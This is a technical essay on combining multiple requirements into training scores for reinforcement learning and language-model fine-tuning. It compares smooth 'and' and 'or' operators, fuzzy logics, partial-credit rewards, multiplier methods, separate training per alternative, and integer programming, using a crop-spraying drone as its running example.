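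The reason is how the score behaves when the first margin is near 0 and the second part holds by a much larger margin r. For a small positive ε, boundedness keeps the score at or above −ε when the first margin is −ε, and at or above ε when it is ε. The score is 0 when the first margin is 0. Its slope there is therefore at most 1 on the failing side and at least 1 on the passing side. Weak smoothness makes the two slopes equal, so both are 1, and margins of −ε and r score almost exactly −ε. Scale invariance lets us divide everything by ε, so margins of −1 and r/ε score almost exactly −1. As ε shrinks, r/ε goes to infinity.

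### An operator with all six properties

Varnai and Dimarogonas built an operator that meets the whole list. Let m be the lowest margin, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m measure how far part i lies above it, relative to m. A positive constant ν sets how closely the operator follows the minimum. The score is:

- m × Σ exp((1 + ν)dᵢ) / Σ exp(νdᵢ), if m is negative;
- Σ ρᵢ exp(−νdᵢ) / Σ exp(−νdᵢ), if m is positive;
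- 0, if m is 0.

Both formulas give the lowest part a weight of 1 and give the other parts less weight the further they are above it. The main alternative in the comparison is the arithmetic-geometric mean. If any part fails, it averages all the margins, counting positive ones as zero. If all parts hold, it adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1.

The next table keeps field 3 at 500 units (a margin of −300) and varies field 2. It shows the sum of violations with its sign reversed, so that higher is better in every row.

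| Delivered to field 2 | 600 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of violations, sign reversed | −600 | −450 | −300 | −300 |
| Minimum | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −300 | −225 | −150 | −150 |
| New operator, ν = 3 | −300 | −278 | −291 | −299 |

The new operator's score does rise overall as field 2's delivery falls from 600 to 450 units. But the score peaks when delivery is about 490 units and then declines, so cutting delivery from 450 units to the field's limit of 300 lowers the score from −278 to −291. For the trial policy, an agent that follows this score has a slight reason not to fix field 2 until it has made progress on field 3. Varnai and Dimarogonas consider this an advantage because it encourages the agent to improve all the parts more or less together.

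Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked the operator with a proof assistant. The original proof of shadow-lifting covered only one of two cases, and they proved the other. They also proved that the operator approaches the minimum as ν grows. Shadow-lifting disappears in that limit, so the choice of ν is a compromise between shadow-lifting and closeness to the minimum.

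An operator with both shadow-lifting and idempotence also cannot be associative, so regrouping the parts of a long "and" can change its score. If the operator were associative, margins of 1, 1 and 1.1 would reduce to 1 and 1.1, because idempotence merges the two equal parts. Margins of 1, 1.1 and 1.1 would reduce to the same pair and get the same score, but shadow-lifting requires a higher score for the second case because it has made more progress. A program that combines parts two at a time, computing "(a and b) and c" instead of "a and b and c", will therefore not compute the operator its designer intended.

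Requirements in a sum can be regrouped without changing the total, and unlike the maximum, the sum reflects progress on every requirement. But it isn't idempotent, so listing the same requirement twice doubles its penalty. None of the seven logics compared by Affeldt and colleagues has every property they looked for.

### A robot with two regions to visit

To test whether shadow-lifting speeds up learning, Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated a robot that had to keep visiting two nearby circular regions, reaching each at least once every 4 seconds in a 10-second run, while using little energy. The learning algorithm tried random variations of the robot's controls and moved towards those that scored well. It could settle on two natural routes, but one required the robot to travel 1.11 units in a second, faster than its top speed of 1 unit per second. The algorithm could also use guidance, a built-in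 controller that nudged the robot towards the better route.

They ran each combination of score and guidance 25 times. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Score for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task 20 to 25 percent faster than the minimum. Without guidance, however, the robot took the impossible route more often with the new operator, succeeding in 15 runs against 21 with the minimum. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that shadow-lifting helps an agent find the right solution.

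The arithmetic-geometric mean also has the shadow-lifting property, but it performed worst in the experiment. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it gives too much credit for improving a part that is already doing well. Its score is also discontinuous. If one margin is 10 and the other rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the score jumps from −0.005 to 2.33, and their learning algorithm handles such jumps poorly. The experiment covers one small task and one algorithm, so it doesn't show which operator is best in general.

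### Log-sum-exp

A more common smooth substitute for the maximum of n numbers is the log-sum-exp:

soft maximum = (1/β) × ln(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)).

The soft minimum is the soft maximum formula with the signs reversed, −(1/β) × ln(exp(−βx₁) + … + exp(−βxₙ)). As the constant β, called the sharpness, increases, the largest exponential dominates the sum more and the result gets closer to the true maximum or minimum.

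The error has a simple bound. The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, exp(β × max), and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

max ≤ soft maximum ≤ max + (ln n)/β,

and, by the same argument, the soft minimum lies between min − (ln n)/β and min. With two parts and β = 5, the error is at most 0.14. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, apply the approximation to time steps, and their bound on the lost probability of success has the same form.

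With this substitute, every part contributes to the gradient, so improving any of them raises the score. Divided by their thresholds, the trial policy's margins are −0.5 in field 2 and −0.375 in field 3. With β = 5, their soft minimum is −0.59. A small improvement in field 2's margin raises the score by 65 percent of that improvement, and a small improvement in field 3's raises it by 35 percent. At β = 50, field 2's share rises to 99.8 percent, and improving field 3 again has almost no effect.

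The division by thresholds matters because log-sum-exp isn't scale-invariant. With the raw margins of −150 and −300, a sharpness of 5 already gives almost exactly the minimum, and a naive program would overflow when computing exp(1500).

Log-sum-exp isn't sound either. Suppose an "or" has two alternatives with margins of −0.1, so both fail. With β = 5, the soft maximum is −0.1 + (ln 2)/5, or about +0.04, so the agent gets a positive score as if it had complied. For "and", the error is conservative. Two margins of +0.1 meet both requirements, but their soft minimum is about −0.04, so the agent needs larger margins to get a positive score.

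The designer can correct the "or" by subtracting (ln n)/β from the soft maximum. The result never exceeds the true maximum, so a positive score again means that some alternative holds. The matching correction for "and" adds (ln n)/β to the soft minimum. This makes the operator idempotent but lets the score exceed the true minimum. Margins of −0.1 and 0.5 then score about +0.03, even though the first part fails. The corrected operator is smooth and idempotent, so by the theorem above it cannot be sound. In a formula that contains both connectives, the designer can correct only the "or" and leave the "and" unchanged.

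### Power means

Another group of operators combines scores between 0 and 1. They come from fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth and has several versions of "and". Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) tested these operators in gradient-based learning in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* and found many of the best-known ones highly unsuitable. For example, the Łukasiewicz operator scores two parts as max(a + b − 1, 0). For n parts, it subtracts n − 1 from the sum of their scores and sets negative results to 0. Ten parts that are each 85 percent satisfied add up to 8.5, which is less than 9, so the score is 0 and stays at 0 if any one part improves. The product of the same ten scores is about 0.2 and rises with each of them. But the product isn't idempotent, so it falls as the designer adds more parts with the same score.

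El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use power means instead. They call the score of each objective its fulfilment, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and combine n of them as

M_p = ((f₁^p + … + fₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

A lower p makes the combination stricter. For fulfilments of 0.9 and 0.3, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 0.6. The limit at p = 0 is the geometric mean, 0.52, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 0.45. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, 0.3. Here, "and" requires p to be zero or less. "Not" turns a fulfilment f into 1 − f, and "or" again follows from "and" and "not".

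For any such p short of the limit, the score is 1 only if every part is completely fulfilled. The score rises whenever any part does, unless another part is at 0. A single part at 0 makes the whole score 0, which hides progress on the other parts until that part improves.

A designer can also make one part less urgent by replacing its fulfilment f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5, a fulfilment of 0 counts as 0.33, so neglecting that part lowers the combined score less and the agent attends to the others first. For a simulated moon lander, El Mabsout and colleagues set δ to 0.5 for fuel economy, 0.1 for leg contact and for landing, and 0 for staying close to the pad.

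The agent learns one long-run value for each objective and applies the "and" to these values instead of to step rewards. Each value is the discounted sum of the objective's fulfilment at each step, multiplied by 1 − γ. If fulfilment is between 0 and 1, the sum is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this scaling keeps the value between 0 and 1.

The result depends on whether "and" is applied at each step or to long-run values. Suppose a drone can be over only one field at a time, must serve fields 1 and 3, and divides its time equally between them. At every step one field has a fulfilment of 1 and the other 0, so a step-by-step "and" is always 0, however well the drone flies. The long-run values are about 0.5 each, and their "and" is also about 0.5. But if two things must be true at the same moment, such as a low speed and a safe height, combining long-run values wrongly gives credit to an agent that alternates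 between them.

A high combined score also guarantees something about the weakest part. For a given score y, the weakest part is lowest when all the others are perfect, in which case y^p = (n − 1 + f^p)/n. Solving for f gives the bound:

lowest fulfilment ≥ (n(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p).

With two parts and p = −2, a score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.82 for each part, and a score of 0.5 guarantees 0.38. The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a score of 0.9, which contradicts its own formula. An ordinary average of 0.5 would guarantee nothing, since one part could be at 1 and the other at 0. The guarantee weakens with more parts, and with ten, a score of 0.9 guarantees only 0.55 for each.

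El Mabsout and colleagues tested the logic together with their own learning algorithm and measured performance by the benchmarks' original rewards. On the moon lander, the combination reached the target reward in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the best competing method and 128,000 for the algorithm theirs extends. On a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 27,400, 66,600 and 154,400. Their algorithm also included other changes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the logic.

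A more direct test removed only the logic. After 48,000 steps of training, the hopper earned an average of 2,289 with the logic and 750 without it. Agents trained without it often stood still, which earns about 1,000 under the original reward because staying upright earns points at every step. The power mean gave standing still a score of 0.00004 because the speed objectives were almost completely unfulfilled. However, the new specification also included objectives for moving every limb forward, which the original reward lacks, and these may account for part of the gain. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that their algorithm reaches lower final performance, and that overestimated values can upset the balance between objectives.

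### Ranking the parts

All the scores so far treat the parts as equals, apart from weights and offsets. But a passenger car that avoids walls, finishes its lap and steers smoothly should not trade a collision for smoother steering. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, rank requirements in three classes, with safety above the target and the target above comfort. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds in the current state and 0 if it fails. The others have graded scores from 0 to 1. Each requirement's score is then multiplied by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, and the products are added up:

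Ψ(s) = Σ r(φ, s) × (product of r(φ′, s) over every φ′ ranked above φ).

Here s is the state, φ is a requirement and r is its score. The racing car has one safety requirement, one target and five comfort requirements. Suppose it is clear of the walls, halfway through its lap, and scores 0.8 on each comfort requirement. Then Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × (5 × 0.8) = 3.5. If the car hits a wall, its safety score becomes 0, and because that score multiplies every other term, Ψ drops to 0. In a plain sum, the same crash would only lower the total from 5.5 to 4.5.

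Berducci and colleagues give the agent a basic reward of 1 for each step at the target and end the run if the agent violates safety. They also add the change in Ψ from each state to the next, rather than Ψ itself. Over a whole run, these changes sum to the final value of Ψ minus the initial one. If Ψ has the same fixed value at the end of every run, the additions can't affect which policy is best, but they still guide the agent at every step.

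The basic reward does not account for smooth steering, and this guarantee means that the additions leave the best policy unchanged, so comfort does not affect which policies are best. It can affect only how learning proceeds and which of several equally good policies the agent finds. A designer who requires smooth steering must still penalise jerky steering.

### Partial credit in language-model training

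Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to follow instructions with several checkable requirements, such as a word limit, a format and a list of points to cover. A program or another model checks each requirement and returns 1 or 0. An all-or-nothing reward is given only if every check succeeds, which corresponds to the maximum of the violations. A fraction-satisfied reward equals the share of checks that succeed, which corresponds to the sum of the violations.

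Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, describe the all-or-nothing reward as sparse, because a weak model may never produce an answer that meets every requirement. If a model meets each of ten requirements 80 percent of the time, independently, only 11 percent of its answers receive any reward. They also describe the fraction-satisfied reward as ambiguous, because two answers can get the same score while failing different requirements. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) nonetheless used the fraction-satisfied reward to train a model on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria.

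*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared the two rewards on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

| Type of instruction | Before training | All-or-nothing | Fraction satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex request in one message | 60.7 | 66.4 | 49.8 |
| Context carried over from earlier messages | 51.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Standing instructions from a developer | 42.4 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
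| Average | 51.4 | 58.1 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average score, but the test counts only perfect answers, which favours a model trained with that reward. The fraction-satisfied reward did much better on carried-over context but made the model worse on complex single requests than it was before training. One suggested explanation is that the checker makes mistakes on individual criteria, which adds noise to the fraction.

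A larger gap appears in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trained a model to write solver programs. When any solution that broke a constraint received zero reward, 97.8 percent of solutions passed, averaged over three training runs. When each violation instead deducted 0.15 points out of 1, only 57.4 percent did. The deduction may have been too small, since a solution worth 0.9 with two violations still earns 0.6, more than a valid solution worth 0.5.

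In a driving task, by contrast, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training directly on a score with hard constraints gave worse results than training with a separate multiplier for each constraint, even when the hard score was used for evaluation. The paper attributes this to the separate terms still guiding the model when it violates some of the constraints.

A theoretical result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the findings differ. In the simplest version of the theory, training strengthens an answer at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives a half-correct answer 20 percent of the time and a fully correct one 1 percent of the time, and the rest earn nothing. If the half-correct answer earns 0.5 and the correct one earns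 1, the average reward is 0.11. Training then strengthens the half-correct answer at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078 and the correct one at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.009, so the model settles on the half-correct answer first and may stay there for a long time. Without partial credit, the average reward is 0.01, so training strengthens the correct answer at a rate of about 0.01 and weakens the half-correct one.

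Partial credit is therefore harmful when the model already produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. But when fully correct answers are so rare that the model never produces one during training, the all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. The designer can check which case applies by sampling answers from the model before training.

Weighted fractions also let a model make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold and score each group as a single item. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate similar to the ranking by Berducci and colleagues. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied. Additional criteria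 count only if the answer passes this gate.

*ScopeIF* (2026) keeps the partial credit but limits it. Each satisfied requirement adds a fixed step to the reward, and the violated ones add a smaller amount that shrinks exponentially with the size of the violation. Near misses therefore add more than large violations, but no number of near misses adds as much as satisfying one more requirement.

Another approach is to keep the all-or-nothing reward and change the task. *Replay Failures as Successes* takes an answer that met some of its requirements, deletes the unmet ones from the instruction, and trains on the pair as a success. For example, an answer that meets the word limit but ignores the required format earns the full reward once the format requirement is deleted. The model also trains on the original instruction, for which the same answer still earns nothing.

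## Requirements of which one suffices: minimum, product and separate training

The original spraying rule holds if field 2 receives at most 300 units or field 3 receives at least 800. The trial policy delivers 450 units to field 2 and 500 to field 3, so it misses these limits by 150 and 300. A penalty for the whole rule should be zero when either violation is zero. Both the minimum and the product of the violations have this property. For the trial policy, they are min(150, 300) = 150 and 150 × 300 = 45,000.

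### Minimum and product

| Change to the trial policy | Violations | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 and 300 | 150 | 45,000 |
| Field 2 gets 50 less | 100 and 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Field 3 gets 50 more | 150 and 250 | 150 | 37,500 |
| Field 2 gets 50 more, field 3 gets 200 more | 200 and 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Field 2 gets 150 less | 0 and 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Field 3 gets 300 more | 150 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

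The minimum and the product agree on which policies comply if the designer calculates them from violations rather than margins. If two requirements fail with margins of −150 and −300, multiplying the margins gives +45,000, which looks like success.

Under the minimum, progress on field 3 earns no credit until field 3 becomes the nearer alternative. This shadowing does less harm than in an "and", because only one alternative has to be met. But it becomes a problem when the nearer alternative is impossible to meet, because the agent keeps working on it.

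To train on either score, the algorithm converts the score's slopes into rewards for single steps. With the minimum and a penalty weight w, each step over field 2 gives a reward of −w, and steps over field 3 have no effect. With the product, each step over field 2 gives −300w and each step over field 3 gives +150w. The size of the product's slope for one field equals the other field's violation, so the requirement closer to being met has the larger effect on the reward.

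An agent that follows the product's slopes exactly keeps the difference between the squares of the two violations constant. When field 2's violation reaches zero, field 3's has fallen from 300 to √(300² − 150²), or about 260. The agent has delivered about 40 units to field 3 that the rule did not require.

The product's two pushes can also cancel. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier whose probability for "people" must be either very small or very large. Suppose the limits are 5 and 95 percent. At 40 percent, the violations are 0.35 and 0.55. The minimum pushes the probability down with a slope of 1, while the product's pushes largely cancel, leaving a slope of 0.2. At 50 percent, they cancel completely and the product's slope is zero.

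The product also becomes a weak penalty when both violations are small. If a policy violates both alternatives by x, the penalty is proportional to x with the minimum but to x² with the product. Like a quadratic penalty, the product can therefore leave a small violation at any finite weight.

Changing the units rescales the product more than the minimum. If the designer records deliveries in hundreds of units, the minimum falls from 150 to 1.5, but the product falls from 45,000 to 4.5, so its weight has to be 10,000 times larger to have the same effect. Dividing each violation by its own threshold switches the minimum to field 3, but it only multiplies the product by a constant, so a unit less in field 2 still counts twice as much as a unit more in field 3.

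### DL2 and the fuzzy logics

DL2 adds violations for "and" and multiplies them for "or". Fischer and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is zero exactly when the formula holds.

However, a product inside a sum can outweigh the other terms. Suppose the farmer adds the requirement that field 1 receive at least 300 units. The new term's slope is 1, while the spraying rule's slopes are 300 and 150, so the agent will mostly ignore the new requirement. Fischer and colleagues similarly report that when two terms of a sum differ in magnitude, gradient methods optimise one of them too greedily. They therefore take simple constraints, such as a maximum distance from a given image, out of the loss and enforce them directly.

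The fuzzy logics combine scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Subtracting the trial policy's normalised violations from 1 gives a = 0.5 for field 2's alternative and b = 0.625 for field 3's. The last two columns of the table show how fast the result of the "or" improves as a or b improves. In the DL2 row, a and b are the normalised violations themselves, 0.5 and 0.375, and a lower result is better.

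| Logic | "And" | "Or" | "Or" for the trial policy | Slope, field 2 | Slope, field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | a + b | a × b | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | a × b | a + b − ab | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | min(√(a² + b²), 1) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
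| Nilpotent | min(a, b) if a + b > 1, otherwise 0 | max(a, b) if a + b < 1, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product logic's "or" is 1 minus DL2's, so the two give the same slopes. The Łukasiewicz and nilpotent operators rate the rule as completely true even when both alternatives fail, so the agent learns nothing from them. Yager's operator with p = 2 does the same once both alternatives score above 0.71. With p = 20, which is closer to the maximum, the threshold rises to 0.97.

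Affeldt and colleagues explain that the Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics have a second "or", the maximum. A designer who reads that a program uses "Łukasiewicz logic" still has to check which "or" it computes.

### What the comparisons found

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on a classifier of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1 percent of the images. The classifier also had to learn when two digits add up to nine. Under one of its rules, such a pair had to be a zero and a nine, or a one and an eight, and so on through ten alternatives. The table gives the percentage of digits it recognised with each operator. Without any rules, it recognised 95.2 percent.

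| "And" and "or" | All other operators from the same logic | Other operators fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.2 | 20.4 |
| Product | 96.1 | 20.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Nilpotent | 95.2 | 96.9 |

The product was best in the first column and worst in the second. The fixed operators in the second column came from several logics and had done well in early trials. An "or" that works well in one formula can therefore fail when the designer changes the operators around it. But the experiment changed "and" and "or" together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "or".

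The same paper shows how training with minima and maxima can get stuck when several "or"s must hold together. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket scores 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the learner raises a to improve the first. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket becomes the worse one and the learner lowers a again. It never raises b or c, although raising both would satisfy the formula. From random starting points, gradient descent solved this formula 88.8 percent of the time. DL2's loss for this formula is (1 − a)(1 − b) + a(1 − c), and minimizing it raises b and c from the start.

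*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) compares DL2 with several fuzzy logics. In one test, a traffic-sign classifier had to rate each group of similar signs as either very likely or very unlikely. Trained without this rule, it complied 50 percent of the time. DL2 raised this to 77 percent, and the fuzzy logics raised it to between 74 and 78 percent. All the fuzzy logics used the product "or" in this test, so the test compares their "and" operators, not their "or" operators.

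Another test by Flinkow and colleagues comes closer to comparing "or" operators, because its if-then rule becomes "not P, or Q" in several of the logics. On small photographs, compliance was 49 percent without the rule, 52 percent with DL2, 73 percent with the maximum and 81 percent with the fuzzy product. On images of clothing, the figures were 84, 89, 81 and 93 percent, in the same order. DL2 and the fuzzy product use the same "or" but differed by 29 points on the photographs, so something else must matter more, and Flinkow and colleagues suspect it is the penalty weight. They tried 15 weights for each logic and found that a badly chosen weight can make a poor operator look better than a good one.

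Affeldt and colleagues conclude that such experiments can't settle which logic is best for training, and study the logics' mathematical properties instead. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) trains with smooth operators that converge to the minimum and maximum, on the hypothesis that these operators suit training best. All of these experiments train classifiers, which can satisfy a rule separately for each image. A reinforcement-learning agent whose rule applies to averages has an additional problem that no choice of operator removes.

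### Mixing two policies that comply

Suppose a drone delivers 0 units to the first of two fields and 10 to the second under policy A, and 10 and 0 under policy B. The rule is "the first field gets at most 2, or the second gets at most 2". Both policies obey it. If the drone picks a policy by coin flip before each flight, it delivers 5 and 5 on average, which exceeds both limits by 3. A mixture of the two policies obeys the rule only if it uses one of them at least 80 percent of the time.

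Neither a single atomic constraint nor an "and" of several can fail this way. This follows from a property of a policy's occupancy measure, which records how much time the policy spends on each combination of state and action. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains every point between any two of its points, and that returns and costs are linear in the occupancy measure. Deliveries are also linear in it.

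Any linear limit that permits both A and B also permits (5, 5), and adding more such limits doesn't help. If the drone can deliver at most 10 units in total, the possible averages form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). All three corners satisfy the rule, so any set of linear limits that permits every compliant policy also permits the whole triangle and has no effect.

Mixing can fail whenever the permitted set is non-convex, meaning that some point between two permitted points is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the disconnected permitted regions that an "or" creates. The classifier that must give "people" less than 5 or more than 95 percent does have disconnected regions. But in the two-field rule, the regions overlap wherever both fields get at most 2 units, and mixing still fails.

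If the rule applies to each flight, the coin-flipping drone always obeys it, because A and B both do. But the averages alone are not enough to check this, because a drone that delivers 5 and 5 on every flight has the same averages and never obeys the rule.

Scoring each flight also makes mixing harmless again. Suppose the designer gives a flight a penalty of 1 if it breaks the whole rule and 0 otherwise. A mixture's average penalty is then the share of its flights that break the rule, which is the average of the shares for its parts. The designer can therefore treat "at most 5 percent of flights break the rule" as an ordinary limit on the average penalty, even though the rule contains an "or". The agent has to observe how much it has delivered so far in the flight, because the penalty depends on the totals.

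A fixed penalty can enforce this limit too. If breaking the rule can earn at most 90 extra reward, and some policy always obeys the rule, a penalty of w per offending flight keeps the share of offending flights at or below 90/w. For a limit of 5 percent, w must be at least 1,800. Jiang and colleagues use a similar argument to set the weight for a ceiling on a single run's cost. But a rule about every flight differs from Zhang and colleagues' rule about averages, and a farmer who cares about the season's total may not need a per-flight rule.

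### Why multipliers fail

Ordinary multiplier methods assign a separate multiplier to each atomic constraint. Suppose the agent increases field 3's delivery to 900 units but leaves field 2's at 450. This satisfies the spraying rule, which requires only one of the two constraints to hold. But field 2's excess is still 150, so its multiplier keeps rising until the agent cuts that delivery too and both constraints hold.

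The designer could instead use one multiplier for the whole rule and raise it only when both alternatives fail. In the two-field example, the rule's excess is the smaller of the two fields' excesses over 2. Suppose a third policy, C, delivers 5 to each field and earns a reward of 6, while A and B earn 4 each.

While the agent uses C, the rule's excess is 3 and the multiplier rises. The two fields are tied, so the program has to choose which one to penalise. If it penalises the first field, the agent switches to A once the multiplier exceeds 0.4, and if it penalises the second, the agent switches to B. Either way, the excess becomes −2, so the multiplier falls until the agent returns to C.

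Over a long training run, the agent might spend 40 percent of its rounds on C, 30 percent on A and 30 percent on B. The average excess is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the rule appears to hold. But the average deliveries are 5 and 5, which break both alternatives. Averaging over rounds makes oscillation tolerable for "and" constraints, as in the earlier example where the agent broke its rule in one round out of four, but with an "or" constraint the averaging itself can break the rule.

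The mathematical guarantees rely on the same averaging. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best value obtainable with multipliers equals the best reward under the constraints. The proof mixes two policies that satisfy all the constraints, then replaces the mixture with a single policy that has the same occupancy measure and therefore also satisfies them. This step fails when a policy has to satisfy only one of the constraints.

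Methods that allow curved limits also need a convex permitted set. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) looks for a mixture of policies whose long-run measurements lie in a convex target set. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) aims to avoid the averaging over training rounds that some methods for linear constraints rely on, but it also assumes a convex set. Making the multipliers part of the state solved the monitoring task, but it doesn't help here because it works by alternating between behaviours.

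### One training run per alternative

A policy's averages satisfy an "or" exactly when they satisfy at least one alternative. The best compliant policy is therefore the best policy that satisfies one of the alternatives. To find it, the designer can train one agent with only the first alternative as a constraint and another with only the second, then discard any agent that fails its constraint and keep the remaining agent with the highest return. Each training run is an ordinary constrained problem, so multipliers work as usual.

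In the two-field example, training with "the first field gets at most 2" produces a policy that behaves like C on 40 percent of flights and like A on the rest. It delivers an average of 2 to the first field and 8 to the second, and earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Training with the other alternative reverses the deliveries and earns the same reward. The designer has to keep one policy, because alternating between them would bring the averages back to 5 and 5.

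Separate training also lets the designer see how each agent complies before choosing one. For example, an agent trained on field 2's alternative might comply by hardly spraying field 2, and the farmer may prefer the other agent even if it earns less.

The method finds the best policy only if each training run does. Zhang and colleagues trained separate agents in this way as a comparison for their own algorithm, which trains on the whole rule. One of their crop-spraying tasks has a rule with four alternatives:

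| Trained on | Violation of the rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First alternative | 9.3 | −2.1 |
| Second alternative | 9.4 | −14.2 |
| Third alternative | 0 | −16.7 |
| Fourth alternative | 0 | −48.3 |
| Whole rule | 0 | −11.8 |

A designer using separate training would keep the third agent, which earned a reward of −16.7. The agent trained on the whole rule earned −11.8. Since that agent complies, it satisfies at least one of the four alternatives, and the best policy for that alternative must earn at least −11.8. At least one of the separately trained agents therefore fell short of the best policy for its alternative. The lower reward is due to how those agents were trained, not to the idea of training them separately.

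On the running rule, the separate agents did worse. Averaged over ten runs, the violation was 3.5 for agents trained on field 2's alternative and 4.7 for those trained on field 3's, compared with 4.9 for agents trained without any constraint. Both groups of separate agents had standard deviations larger than their averages, so some runs probably complied. A designer can repeat each run several times and keep the best compliant agent, but this multiplies the amount of training.

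The main drawback of separate training is the number of runs. One rule with four alternatives needs four runs, but ten rules that must all hold, each with two alternatives, can need as many as 1,024, one for each combination. At one hour per run, training them one after another would take about six weeks.

Many of the combinations are often unnecessary. The equal-split rule from earlier has eight combinations when written as an "and" of "or"s, but only two alternatives when written as an "or" of "and"s. So two training runs are enough, one for the equal split and one for the three minimums together.

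The designer can also rule out combinations by training with only some of the rules. Suppose a compliant agent earns −15, and the best possible agent constrained only by the first alternative of the first rule earns −20. Adding nine more rules can't raise that reward, so the designer can skip all 512 combinations that include this alternative. This reasoning requires −20 to be the true maximum, but a reinforcement-learning run only shows what one agent achieved. If training stopped at a poor policy, the designer might discard the best combination.

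### Integer programming

Optimisation researchers handle "or" constraints with integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can be applied to policies because finding the best policy is a linear program when the environment's transition probabilities are known. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) describes this linear program, whose variables are the entries of the occupancy measure, one for each state and action pair. Flow constraints balance the time spent in each state against the time flowing into it, which ensures that some policy could produce these entries. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities.

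To add the spraying rule, the designer introduces a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If no field can receive more than 2,000 units, the constraints are:

- delivery to field 2 ≤ 300 + 1,700z;
- delivery to field 3 ≥ 800 − 800(1 − z).

With z = 0, field 2 can receive at most 300 units and field 3 can receive any amount. With z = 1, field 3 must receive at least 800 and field 2 can receive up to 2,000. This is called a big-M formulation, after the letter M commonly used for the large constants that switch constraints off.

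A solver usually begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem back into a linear program. At z = 0.5, the upper limit for field 2 is 1,150 units and the lower limit for field 3 is 400, so the trial policy passes. The relaxed problem can accept policies that break the rule, but its best reward is an upper limit on the reward of any compliant policy. The solver then fixes z at 0 and at 1 and solves each case. With several rules, it fixes one variable at a time and drops every branch whose upper limit is below the reward of a compliant policy it has already found. This is the same shortcut as skipping 512 training runs, but here the limits are reliable because the solver computes them exactly.

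Constants that are too small forbid some compliant policies, while constants that are too large make the relaxed problem nearly useless. For example, if 1,700 were replaced by 1,000,000, then z = 0.001 would allow field 2 to receive 1,300 units while requiring only 0.8 units for field 3.

Pal and Li (2026), in *DisjunctiveNet*, use a tighter relaxation to make a neural network's outputs satisfy such rules. They show that, under mild conditions, "and"s of "or"s of linear constraints can express the same requirements as mixed-integer linear constraints. They replace the permitted set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the two-field example, the hull includes the forbidden point (5, 5). But a linear program with a bounded feasible set has a best solution at a corner, and every corner of the hull belongs to the original permitted set, so a solver that returns a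 corner gives an output that obeys the rules.

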